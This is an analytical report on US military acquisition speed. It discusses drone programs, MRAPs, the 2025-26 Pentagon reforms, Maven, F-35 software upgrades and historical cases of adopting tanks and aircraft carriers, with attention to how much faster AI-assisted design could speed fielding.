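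Troops received the first deliveries about nine months after the announcement. The approvals had therefore been a bottleneck at the start, and removing it saved perhaps a year. One of the main early purchases was the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that Ukraine was already using, so little design work remained.

The later stages were slower. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received only hundreds of systems by August 2025. The exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who had run the effort until a few months earlier, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more under way, and that the goal was on track when he left (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether industry met the deadline.

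The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people involved in Replicator, who gave conflicting explanations for the shortfall. Some said the ordinary contracting process made it nearly impossible to get from an award to a fielded drone in time. Others blamed officials for choosing new companies whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a low priority because it came from the previous administration, and another said the military services bought fewer drones than expected during the handover. Congress also passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

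Nobody has published enough data to separate these causes, but most of them concern money, production and priorities, which a faster design tool would not have changed. Better design might have helped with the unfinished prototypes.

### Larger drone programs since 2025

The Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under US Special Operations Command in 2025, and then started much larger programs.

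| Effort | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator's first phase | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds delivered by then |
| Drone Dominance Program | More than 200,000 drones by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered and 60,000 more planned by September 2026 |
| Deliveries to US Central Command | No published number | More than 1,300 attack drones, 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026 |

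The Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly each company's product. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet, held early in the year, reached 10 kilometers. In the second, held at the end of the summer, operators flew 1,858 sorties, and all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometers. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the models chosen for the long-range test, but the drones seem to have improved a lot in about six months.

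AI design tools could speed up fielding in a program like this, because companies get a new test and a new chance of an order every few months. A company that can redesign its drone more often between Gauntlets has an advantage over its competitors.

The first two rounds account for about 90,000 of the 200,000 drones, counted by orders rather than deliveries. The third Gauntlet should start in early 2027 and the fourth about six months after the third ends. If the Pentagon keeps to its target, manufacturers may therefore have only months to build much of the remainder.

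The figures for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, do count deliveries. They come from a Pentagon announcement that Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reprints. Around 95 percent of the more than 25,000 systems are defenses against drones, and the Pentagon doesn't say how many of these are interceptors, jammers or simple sensors. Only about 1,400 of the 25,000 are drones or uncrewed vessels of the kind that Replicator promised.

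The Pentagon credits its new purchasing methods for these deliveries. But it spent $782 million on the deliveries in one year, compared with roughly $500 million a year for Replicator, and it had a war with Iran to supply. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a single 2025 law also put between $4 billion and $8 billion into the kinds of systems that Replicator was buying. Because the extra money, the war and the looser rules arrived together, it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

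The US military is starting to change its training and organization as well. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations, which the Pentagon plans to have working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026).

### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

The most successful urgent US military purchase in recent decades was the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects explosions from below. Roadside bombs were killing many US troops in Iraq, and the Humvee, the standard light vehicle, protected them poorly. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Gates later recalled that no senior official, civilian or military, had supported the crash program.

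Thousands of MRAPs reached Iraq within about a year. Hicks and Sherman cite about 75 percent fewer casualties among troops in MRAPs than among those in Humvees. Commanders didn't assign the two vehicles to routes at random, so the true effect could be larger or smaller, but few people doubt that MRAPs saved lives.

GAO judged in 2009 that the approach had worked because the program used only proven technology and products already on the market, kept its requirements to a minimum, and built, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time. Gates also had a nearly unlimited budget. The Marine Corps' former program manager for the vehicles argued that most programs could never repeat this combination of money and high-level support.

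Buying MRAPs quickly had drawbacks. The United States eventually bought about 27,000 of them for more than $40 billion. Several companies built different models, which complicated repairs, training and the supply of spare parts. Many of the vehicles were too heavy for Afghanistan's roads, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter version in 2009. After the wars it scrapped or gave away thousands. Gates would probably have considered these drawbacks acceptable, and with troops dying every week it is hard to disagree.

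The MRAP offers evidence for both sides of the argument about procedure. Marines in Iraq had formally asked for such vehicles in February 2005, more than two years before Gates's order. Armored trucks with V-shaped hulls had existed for decades, so even an instant design tool would not have shortened the delay. The vehicles came quickly once someone with enough authority decided to buy them. But waiving the rules worked because the product was ready and factories could expand, so the same approach would not have worked for a new stealth fighter.

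### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul under which, he said, "speed and volume will rule". He abolished the joint requirements process and replaced it with three decision forums and a fund for buying promising products immediately. The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy, published the same month, contains most of the rest:

- Officials will manage related weapons together as a portfolio, so in principle they can take money from a late program and give it to one that is ready.
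- Programs will scale their test plans to the size and type of the weapon.
- The Pentagon will replace the analysis of alternatives, a long study that compares possible solutions before a program starts.
- It will explore a new route for building and testing a complete "kill chain", everything needed to find and strike a target, within 24 months of a request, using products already on the market.

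Congress added its own changes in the defense authorization act for 2026. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to make sure the acquisition system delivers what the forces need "expeditiously" and gives priority to the people who will use the weapons. It also supports management by portfolio and encourages competition and commercial purchases. One provision directly concerns design and requires each military department to write a standard framework for digital engineering.

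There is almost no evidence yet on whether the reforms work. GAO's average expected time to deliver a first capability rose from almost 12 years to just over 12 in its latest review, but nearly all of those programs began long before the reforms. The number of programs that officially postponed initial operational capability by about a year or more fell from six the year before to two, but that isn't a result of the reforms either, and GAO suspects that several other programs are keeping dates they can't meet. A five-year program that began in January 2026 would not finish until 2031.

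Abolishing the old requirements process should mainly save time before a program formally starts, a period that official cycle times don't count. To measure that saving, the Pentagon would need to record when a unit first asked for a weapon, a date historians can identify for the MRAP.

The changes GAO could measure are staff losses. Of the 48 programs it asked, 40 reported problems with their acquisition workforce and 37 had lost people. In the first half of 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a program that paid them to resign. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them, which left it about a quarter smaller. A hiring freeze made it harder for 25 programs to replace staff. Another office said a recruit from outside government needs eight months to a year to be hired, get a security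 clearance and learn enough to be useful.

It is still unclear whether these staff losses have delayed any weapons. Twelve programs reported heavier workloads, and seven reported losing valuable knowledge. In one office, the remaining employees were working weekends to prevent delays. A reformed office may need fewer people because fewer rules mean less paperwork, but somebody still has to negotiate contracts, judge whether a company's design is realistic and arrange the tests. If AI tools bring in many more designs, a smaller office could become the bottleneck.

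The departures also make the reforms harder to evaluate. If programs slow down over the next few years, supporters of the reforms can blame the loss of staff, and if programs speed up, the administration can say the staff weren't needed.

### Should the Pentagon remove more checks?

People who blame oversight for delay have a good argument about how the system makes decisions. Hicks and Sherman describe years of approvals in which any one of many offices could stop a program but none could approve it alone. Officials may face an inquiry for letting a bad weapon through, but they usually face no consequences for delaying a good one, which leaves troops using older equipment.

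In 2022 the Pentagon set up a team to clear internal obstacles for selected promising programs that were behind schedule or over budget. Hicks and Sherman say the team brought fielding forward by an average of two to four years. If that is right, it saved more time than the 1.8 years gained by making a typical two-year design stage ten times faster. However, Hicks and Sherman helped run these efforts, and they don't list the programs. The Pentagon also chose programs it thought it could help, so the average program would probably gain less.

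GAO puts more of the blame on incentives. The budget process makes the services commit money years ahead, before they know whether a weapon is practical, and pushes them to spend it quickly so they don't lose it to another program. Managers therefore sign large development contracts early and discover the problems later. The F-35 contract let the manufacturer deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its bonus for on-time delivery. Removing a test would not change these incentives, and might keep problems hidden for longer.

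Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that the Pentagon is removing checks faster than it is replacing them. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them. The strategy also ordered the military to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but argue that operators won't trust a system if nobody has found out how it fails, and will work around it. In that case the Pentagon would have deployed the system quickly without gaining much fielded capability. They add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

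The unusable IVAS headsets support the warning, and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office make a similar failure somewhat more likely. The MRAP is a counterexample, because more troops would have died while the military waited for a full set of tests.

Whether a check is worth its time depends largely on how often it finds something serious. Suppose a test takes six months, and a fault that goes unnoticed until after fielding takes two years to put right. If one design in five has such a fault, skipping the test costs an average of 4.8 months in later repairs, so the program comes out slightly ahead. If two designs in five have one, skipping it costs an average of 9.6 months, and the program should run the test. (This assumes that the test catches every such fault and that engineers can fix it quickly at that stage. It also counts only time, and an ejection seat that kills a pilot is not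 just a delay.)

Better design could therefore change which checks are worth keeping. If AI tools cut the share of designs with serious faults from two in five to one in five, the test in this example would no longer save time on average, and the Pentagon could reasonably drop it for low-risk weapons such as small drones. But it would still have to test some designs to know that the share had fallen.

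## Weapons whose capability is mostly software

Some new capabilities require no manufacturing. If a radar, missile or command post already in service has enough computing power, engineers can improve it by sending it new code. Copying the code costs almost nothing, and a thousand units can receive it on the same day. Fielding can therefore happen almost as soon as the code is ready.

Design also makes up a larger share of the remaining work, so speeding it up with AI shortens the total time by a larger fraction. Suppose a new missile takes a year to design, a year to test and four years to build in quantity. Designing it ten times faster cuts the total from six years to 5.1, a fielding uplift of about 1.2. For a software change with the same design and testing times but no production, the same speedup cuts the total from two years to 1.1, an uplift of about 1.8.

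Several steps still separate finished code from something troops can use:

- Integration, in which engineers make the code work with the sensors, networks and other programs around it.
- Regression testing, which checks that everything that worked before the change still works.
- Security approval, the certification that software needs before it can run on a military network.
- Distribution to every aircraft, ship or computer that needs it, including those at sea.
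- Training, so that operators know what has changed and when to trust it.

Even the last of these can delay an update. A defense official told Steckler that a US warship captain fighting Houthi forces from Yemen in 2024 put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using AI in combat.

### Maven and its target counts

The Maven Smart System is software that US military staff use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and Palantir, a data company, later became the main contractor. Maven uses computer vision, AI that recognizes objects in images, to mark possible targets in drone and satellite video. An operator checks them, and the software then compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike each one. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon's AI chief said that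 staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this work and moved the detections between them by hand.

Steckler's Carnegie Endowment paper reports that staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Steckler attributes the figures to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS traces the same gains, tenfold and then fivefold, to an anonymous NGA official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Both accounts probably rely on the same person, whose agency helps to run Maven. Neither explains what counts as processing a target.

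MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports a narrower claim by Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, that in one exercise a unit cut the time between receiving intelligence and engaging a target from hours to minutes.

US forces struck targets more slowly than staff could process them. By Steckler's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed all of them in under three days. Something else, such as the supply of aircraft and missiles or the time commanders needed to approve strikes, probably limited the campaign for most of that time. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that would speed up target processing again, but the tool wouldn't relieve a shortage of missiles.

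The first day was much busier, with more than 1,000 targets struck. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson said in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners can also prepare the first day's targets long before a war starts.

Maven has probably saved a lot of staff time too. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people to match the performance of the 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because an exercise is easier than a war and ordinary computing also improved over those 20 years.

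Steckler argues that faster targeting in Iran did not lead to strategic success. He likens the number of strikes to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of how the war was going. This is a judgment about the whole campaign, and Maven may still have done its job well. But it means a military can process 50 times as many targets without getting much closer to winning. A count of targets also doesn't show whether they were the right ones. An airstrike on a school in Minab, which killed over 175 children and teachers, is under formal investigation, though Steckler doesn't connect it with Maven.

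### How Maven spread

About nine years passed between Maven's founding and the war with Iran. An admiral at US Central Command said in 2024 that the command had about 13,000 Maven accounts but only about 2,500 regular users (Breaking Defense, 2024). By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users across the military. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users by May 2026. Judging by the Central Command figures, many of them may rarely log in.

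The Pentagon decided only in March 2026 to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. A cycle time counted from that decision would start when tens of thousands of people already had the software.

Replacing one part of Maven can also be slow, even when a replacement exists. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Other companies had language models ready to sell, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he couldn't "just turn on a few other models" because fitting one to Maven's classified networks takes a lot of work. The delay came entirely from steps after design, since nobody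 had to design a new model.

### The F-35's Technology Refresh 3

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade to the F-35 fighter's hardware and software, has gone much worse. It includes a new main processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. Many of the weapons and sensor improvements planned for the F-35 depend on it. The first TR-3 software was mainly supposed to let jets with the new hardware do what older jets could already do.

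An F-35 with the TR-3 hardware and software upgrade first flew in January 2023 (Losey, 2023, *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades*). Deliveries of new F-35s stopped that July because the upgrade wasn't ready. Up to 110 jets were in storage, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software, without some combat functions that older F-35s had. The services used these jets for training, and the Pentagon withheld about $5 million for each one.

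GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives three main causes:

- The design of the main processor was immature, so the supplier delivered it late and with faults. Officials said it had matured by July 2025.
- A new set of sensors, which helps the pilot see threats such as missiles, was still in testing and would not be complete until 2026.
- The software was unstable. It caused problems with the radar and displays, and combined software and hardware flaws meant that it did not always start.

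Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, said it had finished its work on the TR-3 upgrade long before the upgraded jets were ready for combat. AIN's *Lockheed Martin F-35 TR3 Upgrade Approaches Combat Capability* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company had completed this work, with one combat capability still to be validated. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) listed the completion of TR-3 among the past year's achievements. But DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reported that 158 TR-3 jets had been delivered by the end of September 2025, and that the US services had received none that were capable of combat. The TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat in June 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

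As a result, the fleet grew while a smaller share of it was usable. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 but 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the latest decline on new jets with unfinished software, though spare parts were also short.

### An update for jets already in service

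TR-3 has had both software and hardware problems. Updates for F-35s that still have the previous hardware, TR-2, are a cleaner test of software because those jets were already flying. DOT&E compares the latest three TR-2 updates.

| Update | Versions planned | Versions needed | First test flight | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | August 2020 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
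| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | April 2021 | May 2022 | May 2022, with fewer capabilities than planned |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | December 2021 | March 2023 | Not released after 45 months |

Operational testers stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of serious faults and poor stability. In fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 reports about its deficiencies, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E sees this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. It calls 30R08 "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of that year. (Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applies the phrase to TR-3 by mistake.)

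AI might have helped a lot with 30R08. Engineers could have used it to write and run many more regression tests before each flight, and to find which change broke an old function. It would have helped less with the shortage of suitably equipped test aircraft. Testers need eight aircraft for most missions, and the program has to plan for 12 because some are always out of service.

Distribution is also a problem, because code that needs a new processor can spread only as fast as depots can install the processors. Most US F-35s have the older hardware and need new parts before they can run TR-3 code. Satam (2026), in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*, reported that a Navy depot completed its first conversions only in June 2026.

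### Updating threat data

Some changes need new data but no new program. The F-35's electronic warfare system relies on a stored library of threats, which a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida updates for US jets. Defense-Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin projects F-35 Block 4 modernization and TR-3 rollout into 2032* mentions a monthly cycle for these updates but doesn't report actual delivery times. If the figure is right, the library could change a dozen times while one version of the jet's main software goes through testing. The difference is plausible because new data leaves most of the program unchanged, so testers have less to recheck.

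### The Pentagon's route for software

The Pentagon has a separate software acquisition pathway, on which programs are supposed to release working code early and improve it in short cycles. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered weapons programs to prefer it for all their software development. GAO found in July 2026 that only three of the costly programs it reviewed were using the pathway, up from none a year earlier. Two of them, a missile-warning ground system and a GPS receiver, moved to it after their five years on the middle tier ran out. The third, the XM30 fighting vehicle, uses it for features beyond the software its contractors are building into the vehicle.

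More programs use modern software methods than use the software pathway. GAO counted 51 programs using approaches such as Agile, in which developers release small improvements often and adjust them based on users' feedback. The count was 55 the year before, though the set of programs reviewed had also changed. Fewer than half reported using a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together every day. GAO warns that the 48 programs using these methods outside the software pathway may not get their full benefit, because the Pentagon's ordinary requirements processes generally don't follow Agile principles.

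The F-35 program also has an agile framework, which DOT&E says has not met expectations. Frequent releases don't help much if each one breaks something that worked before.

### AI-written code and security approval

*Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, June 2025), an essay in War on the Rocks, describes how quickly a military team can now write software. Lavelle founded a Navy software team and has built more than 60 applications for Navy units. An aviator asked him at 9:04 one morning for a tool to plan flights against maneuvering submarines, and he sent back a working version at 12:40. AI wrote all of the code, more than 5,000 lines. A basic version of such a tool usually takes him a couple of weeks, so AI made this part of the work perhaps 20 times faster. However, he needed 30 tests to trust the calculations, compared with five for code written by people.

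A larger figure comes from a 2026 Army pilot program that gave a few hundred soldiers and civilians access to AI agents that write and run code. In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026) describes using these agents to build a database of laws and regulations for other AI agents to search. The work took two weekends, less than 20 hours of his time and about $1,700 in AI charges. Using COCOMO, the estimating tool that Tate applied to weapons software, Green estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken four developers 12 to 13 months.

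That is at least a 300-fold improvement in hours of human work, but no team of four tried the task, and the estimate for one may assume more testing and coordination than a prototype needs. Both authors measured only the time to a working first version. Neither reports how long it took to get the software approved and in regular use across a whole unit, and neither product is a weapon. Military teams don't seem to have published such times for weapons software written with AI.

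Lavelle expects security approval to become the main bottleneck once the military starts building hundreds of prototypes. If a software application takes two weeks to write and six months to approve, writing it in an afternoon shortens the total by only about 7 percent. Officials would also have many more applications to review.

Security testing for weapons already shows signs of strain. F-35 testers carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because their team had lost people. GAO found that only four of 19 middle-tier programs had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended security assessments before moving to another acquisition route. Late tests are risky because a weakness is harder to fix once production has started.

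Lavelle also thought that AI models probably introduced more security flaws than the average human programmer. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so this may no longer be true, but an approving official would still want evidence for each program. AI can supply some of it by drafting the paperwork, searching the code for weaknesses and, more recently, writing machine-checked proofs that certain faults are absent. Approving an environment once and letting many applications use it would also shorten the queue, provided that a flaw in one application couldn't spread to the others. In Green's pilot, the Army had already accredited the environment he worked in, which probably spared him many of the usual checks.

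### Small drones and older aircraft

Lavelle also argues that AI-written software will benefit small uncrewed systems more than older crewed ones. Small systems face lighter checks, so their developers can use each improvement in AI sooner, and the gains build up. He thinks this will eventually make the older aircraft obsolete unless program offices add secure enclaves. These are isolated parts of an aircraft's computer system where new programs could read live data but not affect flight controls.

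The argument that faster design leads to faster fielding is convincing for cheap drones, and Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But a weapon's price probably affects fielding speed more than whether it has a crew. Steckler describes the Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that flew a year after its 2012 contract. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided in 2024 to retire it. Lighter checks also let faults through. Steckler attributes the poor performance of Switchblade attack drones in Ukraine to initial testing that had not prepared them for heavy jamming.

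Lavelle's prediction that older aircraft will become obsolete is harder to accept. Better code won't let a small drone carry a bomber's weapons across an ocean. Crewed aircraft can also benefit from software that is separate from their flight controls, and Lavelle himself suggests tools for predicting part failures and planning pilots' training. Maven can direct a decades-old aircraft to a new target without changing its flight software.

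## How armed forces have adopted new technology

A new weapon or software update can reach every unit in a force and still add little if officers only use it to do their old jobs slightly better. Doctrine, training and careers may all have to change before a military gets the full benefit, and faster design doesn't obviously speed up these changes. Political scientists and historians have studied how militaries adopt weapons mostly through cases where several countries acquired the same kind at about the same time. If countries with similar equipment got very different results, the speed of design probably doesn't explain the difference.

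### Money, fear, promotion and skills

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Together these are its adoption capacity. According to *Book Review*, an essay on his theory in a Yale student journal, Horowitz rates aircraft carriers as expensive and requiring major reorganization, nuclear weapons as expensive but requiring little reorganization, and suicide bombing as cheap but hard for an established group to take up. He expects a military to adapt more easily if it defines its mission broadly, spends more on experiments, and has had a defeat or a change of regime fairly recently.

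Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about who brings about change in armed forces. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argues that armed services left to themselves tend to avoid major changes, which bring uncertainty and threaten established careers. They innovate mainly after a defeat, or when civilian leaders who fear defeat intervene, often with advice from a maverick officer.

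*Winning the Next War* (Rosen 1994) gives civilians a smaller role. In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation starts with respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to win the next war. They create a promotion path for younger officers who specialize in that way of fighting. The change can take a generation, because the younger officers have to rise far enough to command.

Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that spreading an important technology through the economy matters more than inventing it first. The United States didn't make the world's most sophisticated machinery in 1907, but it had more than twice as much machine power per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. It also had many more ordinary engineers who could put the machines to use.

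*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies this idea to armed forces by comparing electricity with submarines. Before the First World War, Russia built submarines nearly as good as Britain's, because a small group of specialists was enough. Electricity required skilled people and suppliers everywhere, and Russia had too few. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted detailed marching orders that the Russians sent by radio.

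Even rich navies were slow to adopt electrical equipment. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship. The US Army had trouble keeping electricians, who earned about $40 a month as sergeants but could get about $100 as civilians.

Ding and Dafoe think AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows the same timetable as electricity. They acknowledge the limits of this rough extrapolation from a single technology. Maven, the US targeting software, already has tens of thousands of users, but Ding and Dafoe would count it as one application among many. Their view of AI's military effects also includes its effect on factories, which could make a military stronger without shortening any particular weapon's schedule.

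In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz suggests that if commercial companies keep leading AI development, military uses may spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries. He adds that high computing costs could have the opposite effect. Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, expect countries with a broad base of AI engineers to stay ahead even if everyone can get the same models.

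### Tanks in France and Germany

Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, and France followed in 1917. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, it used roughly 2,400 tanks, and France had at least as many at the front. Many French tanks had thicker armor and better guns, while about 60 percent of the German tanks were light models that carried only machine guns or a 20-millimeter gun. Even so, German tanks reached the English Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice after six weeks.

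Germany put its tanks into ten armored divisions, together with infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them. Nearly all the tanks had radios, so commanders could redirect them during a battle. France spread a large share of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. Many of these tanks had no radio, and many had a one-man turret, where the commander had to load, aim and fire the gun himself. These design choices made sense for an army that expected tanks to advance slowly beside foot soldiers. Faster design would probably have given France more tanks of this kind.

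The French army's experience in May 1940 suggests that practice mattered as well as equipment. Its cavalry had formed its first light mechanized division in the mid-1930s and had trained with it for years. Two such divisions held up German armor near Hannut in Belgium for about two days. The heavier armored divisions had existed only since January 1940. German troops caught the 1st Armored Division while many of its tanks were refueling, and it lost most of its tanks within about a day. Its tanks were powerful, but it had spent only four months learning to fight as a division. Poor fuel supply and confused orders also contributed to the defeat, though experienced staffs might have handled both better.

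Germany developed its doctrine before its tanks. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks, but after 1919 its army assigned more than 400 officers to study the lessons of the First World War. By 1923 it had published new regulations on combined arms, the use of infantry, artillery and other branches together. It trained with tanks secretly in the Soviet Union from 1929 to 1933, started mass production in 1934 and formed three armored divisions in October 1935. This suggests that a military can save time by working out how to use a weapon before the weapon is ready, and that doing so would let it gain more from faster design.

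### Aircraft carriers in Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, and the United States and Japan both had carriers by the end of 1922. Horowitz writes that the Royal Navy, the world's best at using battleships, at first valued carriers mostly because their aircraft could find targets for its battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies came to use carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own.

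The US Navy learned much about how to use aircraft carriers through practice. On its first carrier, the *Langley*, Captain Joseph Reeves pushed his crews in the 1920s to launch and land aircraft faster and to park them on deck. The number of aircraft on the ship rose from 14 to 42. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal. British crews usually stored each aircraft below deck after it landed, which took longer than parking it on deck. HMS *Ark Royal*, completed in 1938, carried about 60 aircraft, while the slightly smaller USS *Yorktown* carried about 80.

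Career rules support Rosen's explanation. In 1926 Congress required captains of American carriers to be qualified aviators or observers, which gave officers who wanted those commands a reason to train in aviation. Ernest King, who later led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot at 48. In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on carriers from 1918 until the late 1930s, and few fliers could become admirals.

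The table shows how long each force took to get from its first equipment to large-scale use in war.

| Force | Equipment in service | Early step toward the new method | Major use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| French tanks | 1917 | First light mechanized division, mid-1930s | May 1940, with many tanks spread among the infantry |
| German tanks | 1934 (mass-produced models) | First three armored divisions, October 1935 | May 1940 |
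| British carriers | 1918 | Exercises with several carriers, early 1930s | Taranto, November 1940 |
| US carriers | 1922 | Mock attack on the Panama Canal, January 1929 | Midway, June 1942 |
| Japanese carriers | 1922 | Carriers grouped in the First Air Fleet, April 1941 | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 |

The three navies took between 19 and 22 years, partly because they were at peace for most of that time and partly because they were waiting for better aircraft. A carrier aircraft of the mid-1920s couldn't carry a heavy bomb or torpedo far enough to threaten a distant fleet, so the admirals who preferred battleships were mostly right at the time. Faster aircraft design might have settled the argument years earlier, so the delay wasn't entirely organizational.

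Britain also did better with carrier aviation than simple accounts suggest. At Taranto, 21 biplanes from one carrier put three Italian battleships out of action. The Royal Navy expected to fight within reach of land-based bombers, so it had good reason to build later carriers with armored decks, even though those ships could hold fewer aircraft.

A military can adopt a new method very well and still fail to sustain it, as Japan did with carrier aviation. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and superbly trained crews, but its training system had produced few such pilots. After heavy losses in 1942 and 1943, it had to send out much less experienced replacements. The United States trained far more pilots and had new carriers ready for them.

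### Can war shorten the wait?

Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen's long timetable belongs to a slower industrial age. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion. Zhuiko says this meets Rosen's test for a major innovation because it changed doctrine, organization and force structure. In his view, small units and volunteers developed the methods, and senior leaders then spread them.

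Ukraine's experience is a good challenge to the idea that such changes need decades of peace. But two years understates how long the change took, because Ukrainians had used drones in war since 2014, despite resistance from many commanders. Ukraine also fits part of Rosen's theory, because an innovator had a path to promotion, though it took a few years instead of a career. Zhuiko notes that the unit led by Robert Brovdi became the template for the country's drone forces, and in 2025 Brovdi took command of the whole branch.

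### Apache helicopters and the Shadow drone

The US Army has adopted drones much more slowly. In Iraq in 2006, it teamed Apache attack helicopters with drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN. The drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages, and the unit kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. A.T. Ball, the brigade's commander, told Steckler that teaming raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, which would mean a drop of up to three-quarters in the failure rate. Ball was recalling his own unit's performance, though, and Steckler gives no mission records to support the figures.

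The Army didn't build on this experiment. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone, mainly to fill the gap left by a retiring scout helicopter. The Shadow was familiar, and an Apache pilot could take control of it. But it took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Managing the drone also gave already busy Apache crews more work. Some units deployed without their Shadows. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that the infantry had seen the drone as a "valued asset", but that aviation units thought it was "just a liability".

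The Army kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, blames this on a culture that rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders no good way to report that the idea was failing. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the program would end, the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing.

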